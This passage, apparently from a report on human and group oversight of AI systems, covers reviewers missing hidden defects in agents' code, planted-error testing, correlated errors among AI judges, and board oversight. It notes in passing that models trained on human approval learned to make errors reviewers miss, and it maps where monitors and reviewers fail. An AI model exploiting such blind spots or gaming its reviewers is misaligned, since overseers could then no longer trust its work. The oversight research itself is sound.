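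Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The obvious defects have no comparable detection rate, because failed checks revealed them and participants could not hand over the code until the checks passed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the hidden defect and rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, they rated it four or five out of five.

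These people did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. One task asked for a function that adds up a customer's charges, refunds and cancellations. The hidden defect made the function ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The table compares three checks, with illustrative amounts.

| Check | Result if the code is correct | Result with the hidden defect |
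|---|---|---|
| Run the supplied example again | As expected | As expected |
| Enter a €50 charge that was cancelled | €0 | €0 |
| Enter a €50 charge and a €50 refund | €0 | €50 |

Running the example again is a generic check, because it looks for no fault in particular. The second check is aimed at a real risk, but the wrong one. Only the third is diagnostic for this defect. How much a passed check should reassure the reviewer depends on a ratio like the one Goldman used for agreement between experts:

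$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{defective})}$$

If a check gives the same result whether or not the defect is present, the ratio is 1 and passing is no evidence that the defect is absent, however long the check took. Passing the refund check almost rules out the refund defect, but doesn't rule out any others.

The study also traced where people failed. In 40 of the 71 tasks, they checked for a specific risk in the task's requirements. The check produced evidence of the defect in 35 of those tasks, people understood the evidence in 30, and they fixed the defect in 26, or 65% of the 40. When they had not checked for a specific risk, they fixed the defect in two of 31 tasks, or 6%. Most failures happened because people didn't check for the relevant risk, and far fewer because they misunderstood the evidence.

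Skill presumably explains part of that gap. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Experienced developers can also rely on passed checks. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most with at least seven years of programming experience, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

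The refund check requires no programming. A claims manager who has never read code could suggest it, knowing only that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out. Reviewers could look for similar checks in the list of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave them. For each item, they can ask what would come out differently if the agent had got it wrong. A juror can do the same with the face match by asking how the software performed on footage as poor as the security video. Asking the agent to "check the code", as some participants did, lets the agent under review decide what to check.

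Targeted checking takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though they spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the defect. Five extra minutes on each of 40 files would add more than three hours. A busy reviewer would have to reserve such checks for decisions where an error would be serious.

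People fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how their solutions had fared, 51% in the last three. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, although they did extra checks about as often as before (about 91% of tasks, compared with 92%). Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Everyone saw their results, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

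### Notes, questions and checklists

Courts have tried to help jurors understand the evidence itself. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) reports a study for the US Department of Justice with 60 mock juries of eight, drawn from people called for jury duty in Delaware. All of them watched a video of a bank robbery trial in which two hairs from a discarded sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it.

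The experts agreed on the match but disagreed about its value as evidence. The prosecution's expert testified that 99.98% of white men would not match, which left about six men in the area who would. The defence's expert put the figure at 99.80%, which left 57.

Ten juries had no aids. The others could take notes, and most of these also had one or more of three further aids: a chance to send written questions to the DNA experts, a checklist of a page and a half, and a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary, a witness list and the same checklist. Dann and colleagues then scored each juror on eight facts about the DNA evidence.

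| Aids | Average score before deliberation (of 8) | Average score after deliberation (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

No combination of aids led to significantly higher scores than having none, either before or after deliberation. After deliberation, juries with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids scored significantly higher than juries with notes alone, but the notes-only juries had the lowest score of any group, which makes the others look better by comparison. Even the largest gain over juries without aids, made by juries with all four, was about a third of one question.

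*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) looks back on the study, which Hans co-wrote, and says that jurors with some of these aids, especially notebooks and checklists, "performed better". That is true for some of the comparisons, but not for the basic one with juries that had no aids. Hans adds that note-taking and questions often help in other studies, and that this trial lasted only an hour. Notes should matter more when jurors must remember testimony from several days earlier.

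The jurors liked the aids far more than the scores would justify. Of those who had the checklist, 69% found it at least somewhat helpful and 86% said they had reviewed it. But recordings of the deliberations show that only two of the 20 juries with a checklist tried to work through its questions together, and both gave up about halfway. So the experiment mainly tested the effect of giving people a checklist rather than of following one. Jurors who reported using the checklist or the notebook did score higher than those who did not, even after adjusting for education, but this may be because more diligent jurors were more likely to use them.

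Letting jurors ask questions had a similar problem. Only 22% of the jurors who could ask a question did, and 77% of those who gave a reason for not asking said they saw no need. Those who asked had taken about 13 science and mathematics courses on average, compared with nine for those who did not. An invitation to ask questions may therefore be least useful to the people who understand the least. For a director who doesn't know what to ask, a written list of questions that management must answer would work better.

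The checklist is a good model for such a list, whatever its measured effect. Dann, Hans and Kaye reproduce it in full in *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* Jurors first decide whether the robber probably wore the sweatshirt. If not, the DNA cannot help to identify the robber, and they can ignore the experts' dispute. They then decide whether the prosecution's laboratory read and matched the DNA correctly and which expert's calculation to accept. Finally, they estimate how many local men could have left the hairs and how likely it is that the defendant did.

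Two features of the list would carry over to AI oversight. It starts with a question that a layperson can answer and that may settle the matter, and it turns a percentage into a number of people. The prosecutor had argued that because 99.98% of men were excluded, the chance that the defendant was innocent was only 0.02%, and some jurors believed this. Counting people makes the mistake easier to see, because the hairs alone would leave the defendant as one of about six possible sources. Similarly, a director might react differently to "99.8% of decisions are correct" after working out that this means 20 errors in 10,000 decisions.

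The list can't replace an expert, however. One item is whether the prosecution correctly calculated how common the DNA sequence is, which a juror has no means of checking. The scores measure how well jurors understood facts about DNA, so they don't show whether a checklist would help anyone catch a wrong answer. A checklist would still be easy to try, because a page and a half takes a few minutes to read.

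### Planting errors to measure the hit rate

An organisation can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers miss, which none of these steps does. Airports have the longest record of using planted errors. They project fictitious weapons into X-ray images, typically for 1% to 4% of bags, and screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. According to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, screeners then see a message showing whether the threat was planted, and they see another if they miss a planted image. After a planted image, the screener examines the bag again without it, so the test doesn't let a real threat through.

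#### A worked example

Suppose the insurer plants 20 wrong decisions among the files that the claims manager reviews over a month, and the manager finds 12. The estimated hit rate, *ĥ*, is 12/20, or 60%. With so few planted errors, chance alone could have moved this figure a long way. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for *n* planted errors is:

$$\frac{\hat h + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat h(1-\hat h)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

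If a manager finds 12 out of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the manager's detection rate runs from 39% to 78%. If the manager found 60 out of 100, it would run from 50% to 69%.

The estimate also gives a rough count of the real errors the manager missed. If the manager flagged nine real errors in the same month, a hit rate of 60% implies that the files contained about 15 and the manager missed six. At the two ends of the interval, the total would be about 12 or 23. The same uncertainty affects random checks. To rule out a 1% error rate, a reviewer needs 500 clean checks at a hit rate of 60%, but nearly 770 at a hit rate of 39%.

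At three minutes a file, reviewing 20 planted decisions takes the manager an hour, and someone else has to write them and make sure that the insurer never acts on them. They also measure only how often the manager catches errors. To estimate how often the manager flags correct decisions by mistake, the insurer needs some files that a specialist has confirmed are correct.

#### How many are enough

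*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was due to chance. This applied when the average hit rate was below 90%. If nearly everybody finds the images, the scores are too similar to tell screeners apart.

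A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person. Their formula relating reliability to test length implies about 170 images for 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9. At 20 planted decisions a month, the insurer would need over eight months to reach 170. It should not discipline a manager for scoring 12 out of 20 in one month. It could judge the review process as a whole sooner by pooling several managers' results.

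#### When planted errors mislead

A hit rate on planted errors is useful only if it resembles the hit rate on real ones. The airport could check this because it also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. In almost 1,200 of these tests, covering 474 screeners, those who found more planted images were also more likely to detect the real items. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

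Planted errors can be too easy to recognise. Screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. A wrong claims decision that a colleague invents may also look fake, perhaps because it cites a policy number that doesn't exist. The manager would then catch it from a clue that a real error wouldn't contain.

The choice of which errors to plant matters even more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of the defects in a timetable task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Their average confidence was above four out of five on both tasks. An organisation that planted only one of these kinds of error would greatly overestimate or underestimate its reviewers, depending on which it chose. It is safer to plant real errors that specialists have found, in roughly the proportions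 in which they occur, and to report the hit rate for each kind separately.

Planted errors drawn from past reviews leave out the kinds of error nobody has found yet. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval learned to make mistakes that reviewers were unlikely to notice, and such mistakes will be rare in any collection that reviewers have built up. A hit rate from planted errors is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Planting can also raise the hit rate by making errors more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. The estimate may therefore no longer hold if the organisation stops planting errors.

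#### Keeping attention up

Rotating reviewers is also partly meant to raise the hit rate. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on airport security, reports data from planted images showing that screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, then more steeply. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents for the same reason.

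In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task containing the defect came straight after one with an obvious failure, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the alertness caused by a visible mistake can fade after a single success. If so, reviewers may need frequent reminders, and an error planted once a quarter would measure their attention but do little to maintain it.

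#### Planting flaws in the work of AI agents

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test of people supervising an agent. Each session included one dangerous command, which 13.6% of testers rejected. AI companies could run similar tests with the agents they use for their own research.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50. People therefore see about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Testing only these reviewers would reveal little, so a company should plant flaws where the agents do their work, before the monitors have filtered anything. It would then learn how many flaws reach a person and how many of those the person notices. Such figures would fit the reporting standard that Pistillo and colleagues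 propose, under which companies would disclose how far they have handed review and decision-making over to AI agents.

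## Voting, deliberation and division of work among several overseers

Boards, juries and committees decide together, so measuring how well each member catches errors doesn't show how well the group catches them. A group can catch an error that most of its members would miss alone, but it can also outvote or talk over the one member who noticed it.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when voting helps. His *jury theorem* covers voters who choose between two answers, are each right with the same probability *p*, and make their errors independently. For an odd number of voters, *n*, the chance that the majority is right is:

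$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its members only if each member is right more than half the time. If five judges are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 25 such judges this rises to 85%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%.

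People overseeing an AI can be right more than half the time overall but less than half the time on the questions the AI gets wrong. In Recchia's first study, people who questioned a chatbot were right 71% of the time overall, but on only 37.5% of the questions the chatbot had got wrong. Suppose five such people voted independently, and that the questions the chatbot got right were all equally hard, as were the ones it got wrong. Their overall accuracy would rise to 79%, but their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong would fall to 28%. An organisation that judged the panel by its overall accuracy would mistakenly think it had improved oversight.

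### Judges who make the same mistakes

The theorem also requires voters to err independently, which AI judges do not do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that model without an answer key.

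A standard formula converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here *ρ̄* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the judges err on exactly the same questions. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

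In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made the same measurement with other models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) made it for a panel that checked product data for online shops.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
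| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The third row is a concern for anyone who combines judgments from three leading companies' models. Those models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a small model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five.

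Their paper also gives a formula for the accuracy of a panel with correlated errors. The formula assumes that the judges' shared chance of being right varies from question to question, and it predicted the accuracy of these repeated votes to within two percentage points. By this formula, if Condorcet's five judges, each right 60% of the time, had errors as correlated as those of Kohli's models, their majority would be right 62% of the time instead of 68%.

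Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people disagreed on many of the pairs. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

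A correlated panel can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones, so a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. They say in their introduction that this mixture had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but that is true of only one of their two datasets. On the other, the mixture scored 91.5% and the three leading models 93.3%, so adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate.

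An AI safety reviewer reading a developer's report should not treat every AI judge's vote as independent evidence. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain's comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the test counted every vote separately, but not when it counted each pair once.

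People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on these questions. That estimate comes from strangers answering separately, but directors who have all read the same paper from management may be less independent.

### What discussion adds and loses

A vote can't combine facts that different voters hold. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating one, so each votes "guilty". If they told each other everything, they would have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because the best answer becomes visible only when members pool what they know.

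In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and each of the others had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all the points. In the rest, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The students knew that their information might differ.

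The groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had read all the information, but only 18% of the time when the good points were scattered among the members, even though each group still had all the information between them. Discussion also strengthened the initial mistake. In one version of the experiment, 61% of the students favoured the same inferior candidate before discussion and 75% did afterwards.

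A group is more likely to discuss facts that several members know, partly because more people can mention them. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later research confirmed the pattern. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the inferior option most of the time even when they had a financial incentive to find the better one.

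Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information, then the record of a discussion that covered every fact. The participants hardly ever found the best answer, apparently because they judged the new facts by their existing preferences.

### Writing first and revealing later

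In four experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned the other group members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts and were less likely to find the best option (*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, 2010). Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that 90% of group discussions begin with members exchanging preferences.

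Disagreement, however, can help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, had 135 groups of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The working-paper version, *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), gives the counts:

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
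| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for longer than groups that agreed (26 minutes on average, compared with 15) and mentioned more of the available facts (71%, compared with 54%). The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is uncertain, since the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and Stasser and Titus found no such benefit. The benefit of having one member who is right is clearer, but the researchers formed the groups according to members' preferences, and someone who favoured the best candidate on partial evidence may also have been a better judge.

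A board could get some of both benefits by discussing facts before revealing judgments. Before the meeting, each director would send the chair a written judgment and the facts behind it. The discussion would start with facts that only one director had listed, and the directors would reveal their judgments at the end. If the written judgments differed, the chair could allow more time without saying who thought what. The experiments support each part of this procedure but did not test them together.

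Another way to create disagreement is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell found that this led to better decisions but also to more personal conflict, and warned that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see.

### Size, diversity and unanimity

A larger group is more likely to include somebody who knows the relevant fact. If one person in ten has worked with security cameras, a jury of six has a 47% chance of including such a person and a jury of 12 a 72% chance. A larger group is also more likely to include people from different backgrounds. An article from the National Center for State Courts (2022) cites a study of 133 trials in California in which juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of 12 to have at most one Black member. It also cites a 1997 meta-analysis by Saks and Marti,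 which found that larger juries deliberated longer, failed to reach a verdict more often and may have remembered testimony more accurately. None of these findings shows that larger juries reached correct verdicts more often.

In Lu's meta-analysis, larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everybody already knew. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much the group discussed facts that not everyone knew. A twelfth juror who understands cameras therefore helps only if they tell the others what they know.

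Familiarity may make people more willing to share such facts. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that groups of strangers were best at identifying a culprit when everyone had the same clues, while groups in which at least two members knew each other were best when the clues were divided among members. The strangers mostly added up their opinions. Jurors are normally strangers, so a judge may have more reason than a board's chair to ask each member what they noticed.

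Diversity of knowledge is different from diversity of skill. According to *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs with similar ability at a visual task did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with unequal ability did worse. A specialist on a panel of laypeople may be more useful as a source of facts than as one vote among many.

The US Supreme Court is now reconsidering the minimum size of a jury. It allowed juries of six in 1970, relying on what Smith and Saks, in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, call a "functional analysis" of how small juries perform. In June 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge from a Florida chiropractor convicted by six jurors (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). The chiropractor's lawyers base their argument on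 what "jury" meant in 1791, so the ruling may not help settle which size works better.

US criminal juries must be unanimous, so one doubtful member can prolong the discussion. The Supreme Court allowed majority verdicts in 1972 and effectively reversed that decision in 2020. Justice Douglas objected to the 1972 decision on the grounds that such juries "need not debate and deliberate as fully" (*Historically, Jury Size Mattered*, The Jury Expert, 2010).

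### Specialists who can only rule things out

An organisation can ask each specialist only about their own field, instead of asking everyone the same question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes how to do this for questions with a fixed list of *K* possible answers and one specialist for each. For every question, the organisation picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the answer, while a "no" rules out only one option.

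Suppose the insurer's AI assigns each damage claim to one of five causes: storm, fire, burst pipe, subsidence or theft. If the AI is right, it can't have chosen the cause that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of four wrong causes, and the random choice of specialist makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. An AI with accuracy *A* therefore chooses the ruled-out option with probability (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). If *r* is the share of ruled-out options that match the AI's answer, rearranging gives:

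$$\hat A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

This estimate is unbiased, which means it is right on average over many samples. If the insurer checks 500 claims, it can expect about 100 confirmations and 400 exclusions. If the AI chose the excluded cause in 20 of those 400 exclusions, or 5%, its estimated error rate is 4 × 5% = 20%. The insurer can get this estimate even though no specialist could have classified all the claims alone.

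Exclusions carry less information than full answers. For the same precision, the insurer needs this many times more of them:

$$\frac{n_{\text{exclusions}}}{n_{\text{answers}}} = 1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

With five causes and 80% accuracy, the ratio is 4.75. The 400 exclusions give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and combining them with the 100 confirmations reduces it to about six. The method can become very imprecise when there are many options. In a test on 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, an AI's estimated accuracy was 10.8% based on exclusions alone and 19.4% based on full answers.

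Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, who devised the method, tested it on specialists' replies generated from known answers, so the replies contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies some of them. If the insurer's specialists failed to recognise 5% of the claims in their own fields, the estimate of the AI's error rate based on exclusions would be about 24% instead of 20%. The method also requires questions with exactly one correct option, and most board decisions don't fit that form.

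For a single AI system, it would be more efficient to ask the specialist in the field the AI chose. If the AI says "storm", the storm specialist's yes or no settles whether it is right. If the specialists were reliable, this method would expose all 100 of the AI's errors in this example, whereas random selection would expose only about 40. However, the specialists would soon learn that "yes" was usually correct and might start to approve by habit. Random selection avoids this problem, and the insurer can reuse the replies to test the next version of the AI.

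### When one member objects

A panel also has to decide how many objections should trigger a fuller check. The table applies three rules to 1,000 AI outputs, 50 of them wrong. It assumes five independent reviewers, each with the hit rate (37.5%) and false alarm rate (about 18%) from Recchia's first study.

| Objections needed | Errors sent for a fuller check (of 50) | Correct outputs sent (of 950) |
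|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 595 |
| Two | 31 | 209 |
| Three (a majority) | 14 | 41 |

One reviewer working alone would send 19 errors and 170 correct outputs. The panel's sensitivity (*d′*) is between 1.0 and 1.1 under all three rules, compared with 0.6 for a single reviewer. Five people therefore tell errors from correct outputs better than one, and the rule mainly determines how readily the panel objects.

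Lowering the threshold from two objections to one requires about 28 more checks for each additional error found. That is too many for routine claims of a few hundred euros but acceptable when an error would be consequential. For a board approving one system, the lower threshold adds at most one check. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit, because members would be more likely to miss the same errors.

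Members should write down any objection before the discussion, because a lone dissenter often fails to persuade the rest. In the pilot experiment, 38% of the groups with one member who favored the best candidate still chose an inferior one. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, every group that chose the best candidate despite scattered information had started with at least two supporters of that candidate. Under a one-objection rule, a director who doubts the claims agents only has to name something a specialist can check, without having to persuade the other members.

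## Boards and legislatures: reports, advisers and alarms

A director who doubts the claims agents needs concrete evidence, but nearly everything a board knows about its company comes from the managers it oversees. Legislators similarly depend on ministries, lobbyists and the companies they might regulate.

This dependence affects all three steps between an error and a decision to stop it. The people who prepare the papers decide which errors appear in them. The length and wording of the papers affect whether a reader notices an error. A reader who notices one usually needs a majority to act, and then relies on the people responsible for the problem to fix it and report back.

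### What management puts in the papers

In March 2026, an Australian court decided what the directors of Star Entertainment, a casino operator, should have known about money laundering and criminal links at the company. It found that the chief executive and general counsel had breached their duties. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, a statement by the regulator that brought the case, reports the bans and penalties that followed. The judge dismissed the claims against the former chair and six other board members, according to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*.

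These directors were entitled to rely on the two executives to raise serious risks, but neither did, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. Some of the information was in the board papers, but in appendices or in chief executive's reports that played it down. The judge observed that no rational person could properly evaluate every page in the time available. Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* describes his reasoning that directors therefore read what looks important and assume management will clearly flag anything serious. He still criticised the board for not pressing management on whether it was running the casino lawfully.

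ASIC had found similar problems in a 2019 review of large financial companies. Important information was hard to find in dense board papers, and the figures meant to show a company's exposure to risk often gave the board an unrepresentative sample. An insurer's management could do the same by showing its board ten well-handled claims. The directors might then think they had checked the agents' work, but the calculations used for random checks don't apply to examples that management has chosen.

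The review also found that some managers had exceeded board-approved risk limits for months or years. A limit on the claims agents would be equally useless if nobody was required to stop the agents when they exceeded it.

### Hours, pages and knowledge of AI

Directors of US public companies spend roughly five or six hours a week on each board. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports figures from a directors' association showing that independent directors spend more than 300 hours a year, up from less than 250 a decade earlier. The *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) by Spencer Stuart, a firm that recruits directors, gives 242 hours for public companies.

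Directors spend little of this time together. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) found that boards of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index met 7.7 times on average in 2024, slightly less often than 20 years earlier, although regulators and investors had given them many more subjects to cover. Boards had not grown either, and their committees did not meet more often. If a meeting lasts six hours, half an hour on the claims agents takes about 1% of the board's meeting time for the year.

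The papers are also long. In ASIC's 2019 review, the papers for a board's risk committee averaged 293 pages, and 703 at one company, according to Investor Daily's *ASIC slams industry's non-financial risk management*. Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* gives almost the same average, 294 pages, for the full board papers of large companies. It estimates that a director can read up to 30 pages an hour but spends only three to four hours on each set, enough to read at most 120 of the 294 pages properly. Unlike ASIC, Board Intelligence has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells software for preparing board papers.

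Few directors have a background in AI. The Conference Board, a non-profit business research group, reports in *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) that 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise by 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Of 130 executives it surveyed, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. The survey recorded executives' impressions and did not test the directors.

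Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as expertise. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports that a quarter of companies have three or more non-executive directors with AI skills. If that also refers to the S&P 500, such directors hold at least 375 board seats, whereas 2.7% of the roughly 5,400 seats in the index is about 146. At least one of the definitions must be misleading, and a reader can't tell which from the percentages.

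Boards also learn about AI from the people they oversee. Society for Corporate Governance's *AI governance from principles to practices* (2026) reports that, in the same survey of executives, 67% said their boards learned through discussions in regular meetings, 49% through briefings from managers or experts and 42% from outside advisers. If managers misunderstand the claims agents, they will pass on the misunderstanding in their briefing and leave the board less able to detect it.

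The Australian financial regulator APRA examined large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. Its *Letter to Industry on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that many boards still lack the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI risks and rely too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. Internal auditors, who might give a board a second opinion, often lacked the skills to assess AI agents.

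### Whether expertise and attention help

Accounting offers the best evidence on whether one knowledgeable director makes a difference. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (2004), Abbott, Parker and Peters compared 88 US companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies were less likely to need a correction if their audit committee included a financial expert, was fully independent of management, or met at least four times a year.

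This doesn't prove that the experts prevented mistakes, because a company that cares about accurate accounts may both appoint an expert and hire better accountants. Corrections also include only the errors that somebody found. An expert who uncovered an old mistake would add to the count, so the study could understate an expert's value as well as overstate it.

In *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2006), Fich and Shivdasani called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more board seats. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left. But directors with many seats may bring useful experience and contacts. In *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (2013), Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan found that busy directors were associated with higher value at newly listed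 companies, which may need advice more than supervision.

Masulis and Zhang came closer to an experiment in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?* (2019). They studied events that distracted a director but had nothing to do with the company, such as an illness or trouble at the director's main employer. In a typical year, such events seriously distracted about a fifth of independent directors. These directors attended fewer meetings. Companies with more distracted directors lost value, made less profitable acquisitions and produced poorer accounts. A director's illness is unlikely to result from the company's problems, so the study is much better evidence that attention matters.

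None of these studies measured how often directors catch an error placed in front of them, and none concerned AI. Their findings may not apply to AI expertise, because accounting has settled rules and outside auditors, and a director's knowledge of it stays useful for decades, while knowledge of one generation of AI agents may not.

The direct evidence on AI is weaker still. Business Chief (2026) cites an MIT study in which companies with "AI-savvy" boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers'. Profitable technology companies probably find it easier to recruit such directors, so the gap is poor evidence that the directors caused the profits. Appointing someone who understands AI is still a sensible precaution, particularly if that person can tell the others what to ask.

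### The duty to maintain a reporting system

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings major risks to the board. Directors can breach this duty by setting up no such system or by consciously ignoring its reports. The doctrine dates from the *Caremark* case of 1996, but shareholder suits based on it rarely got past the early stages until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019.

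That case concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the minutes did not show that they had told the board. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. It reasoned that a company that makes only ice cream depends on food safety, so its directors had to try to monitor it.

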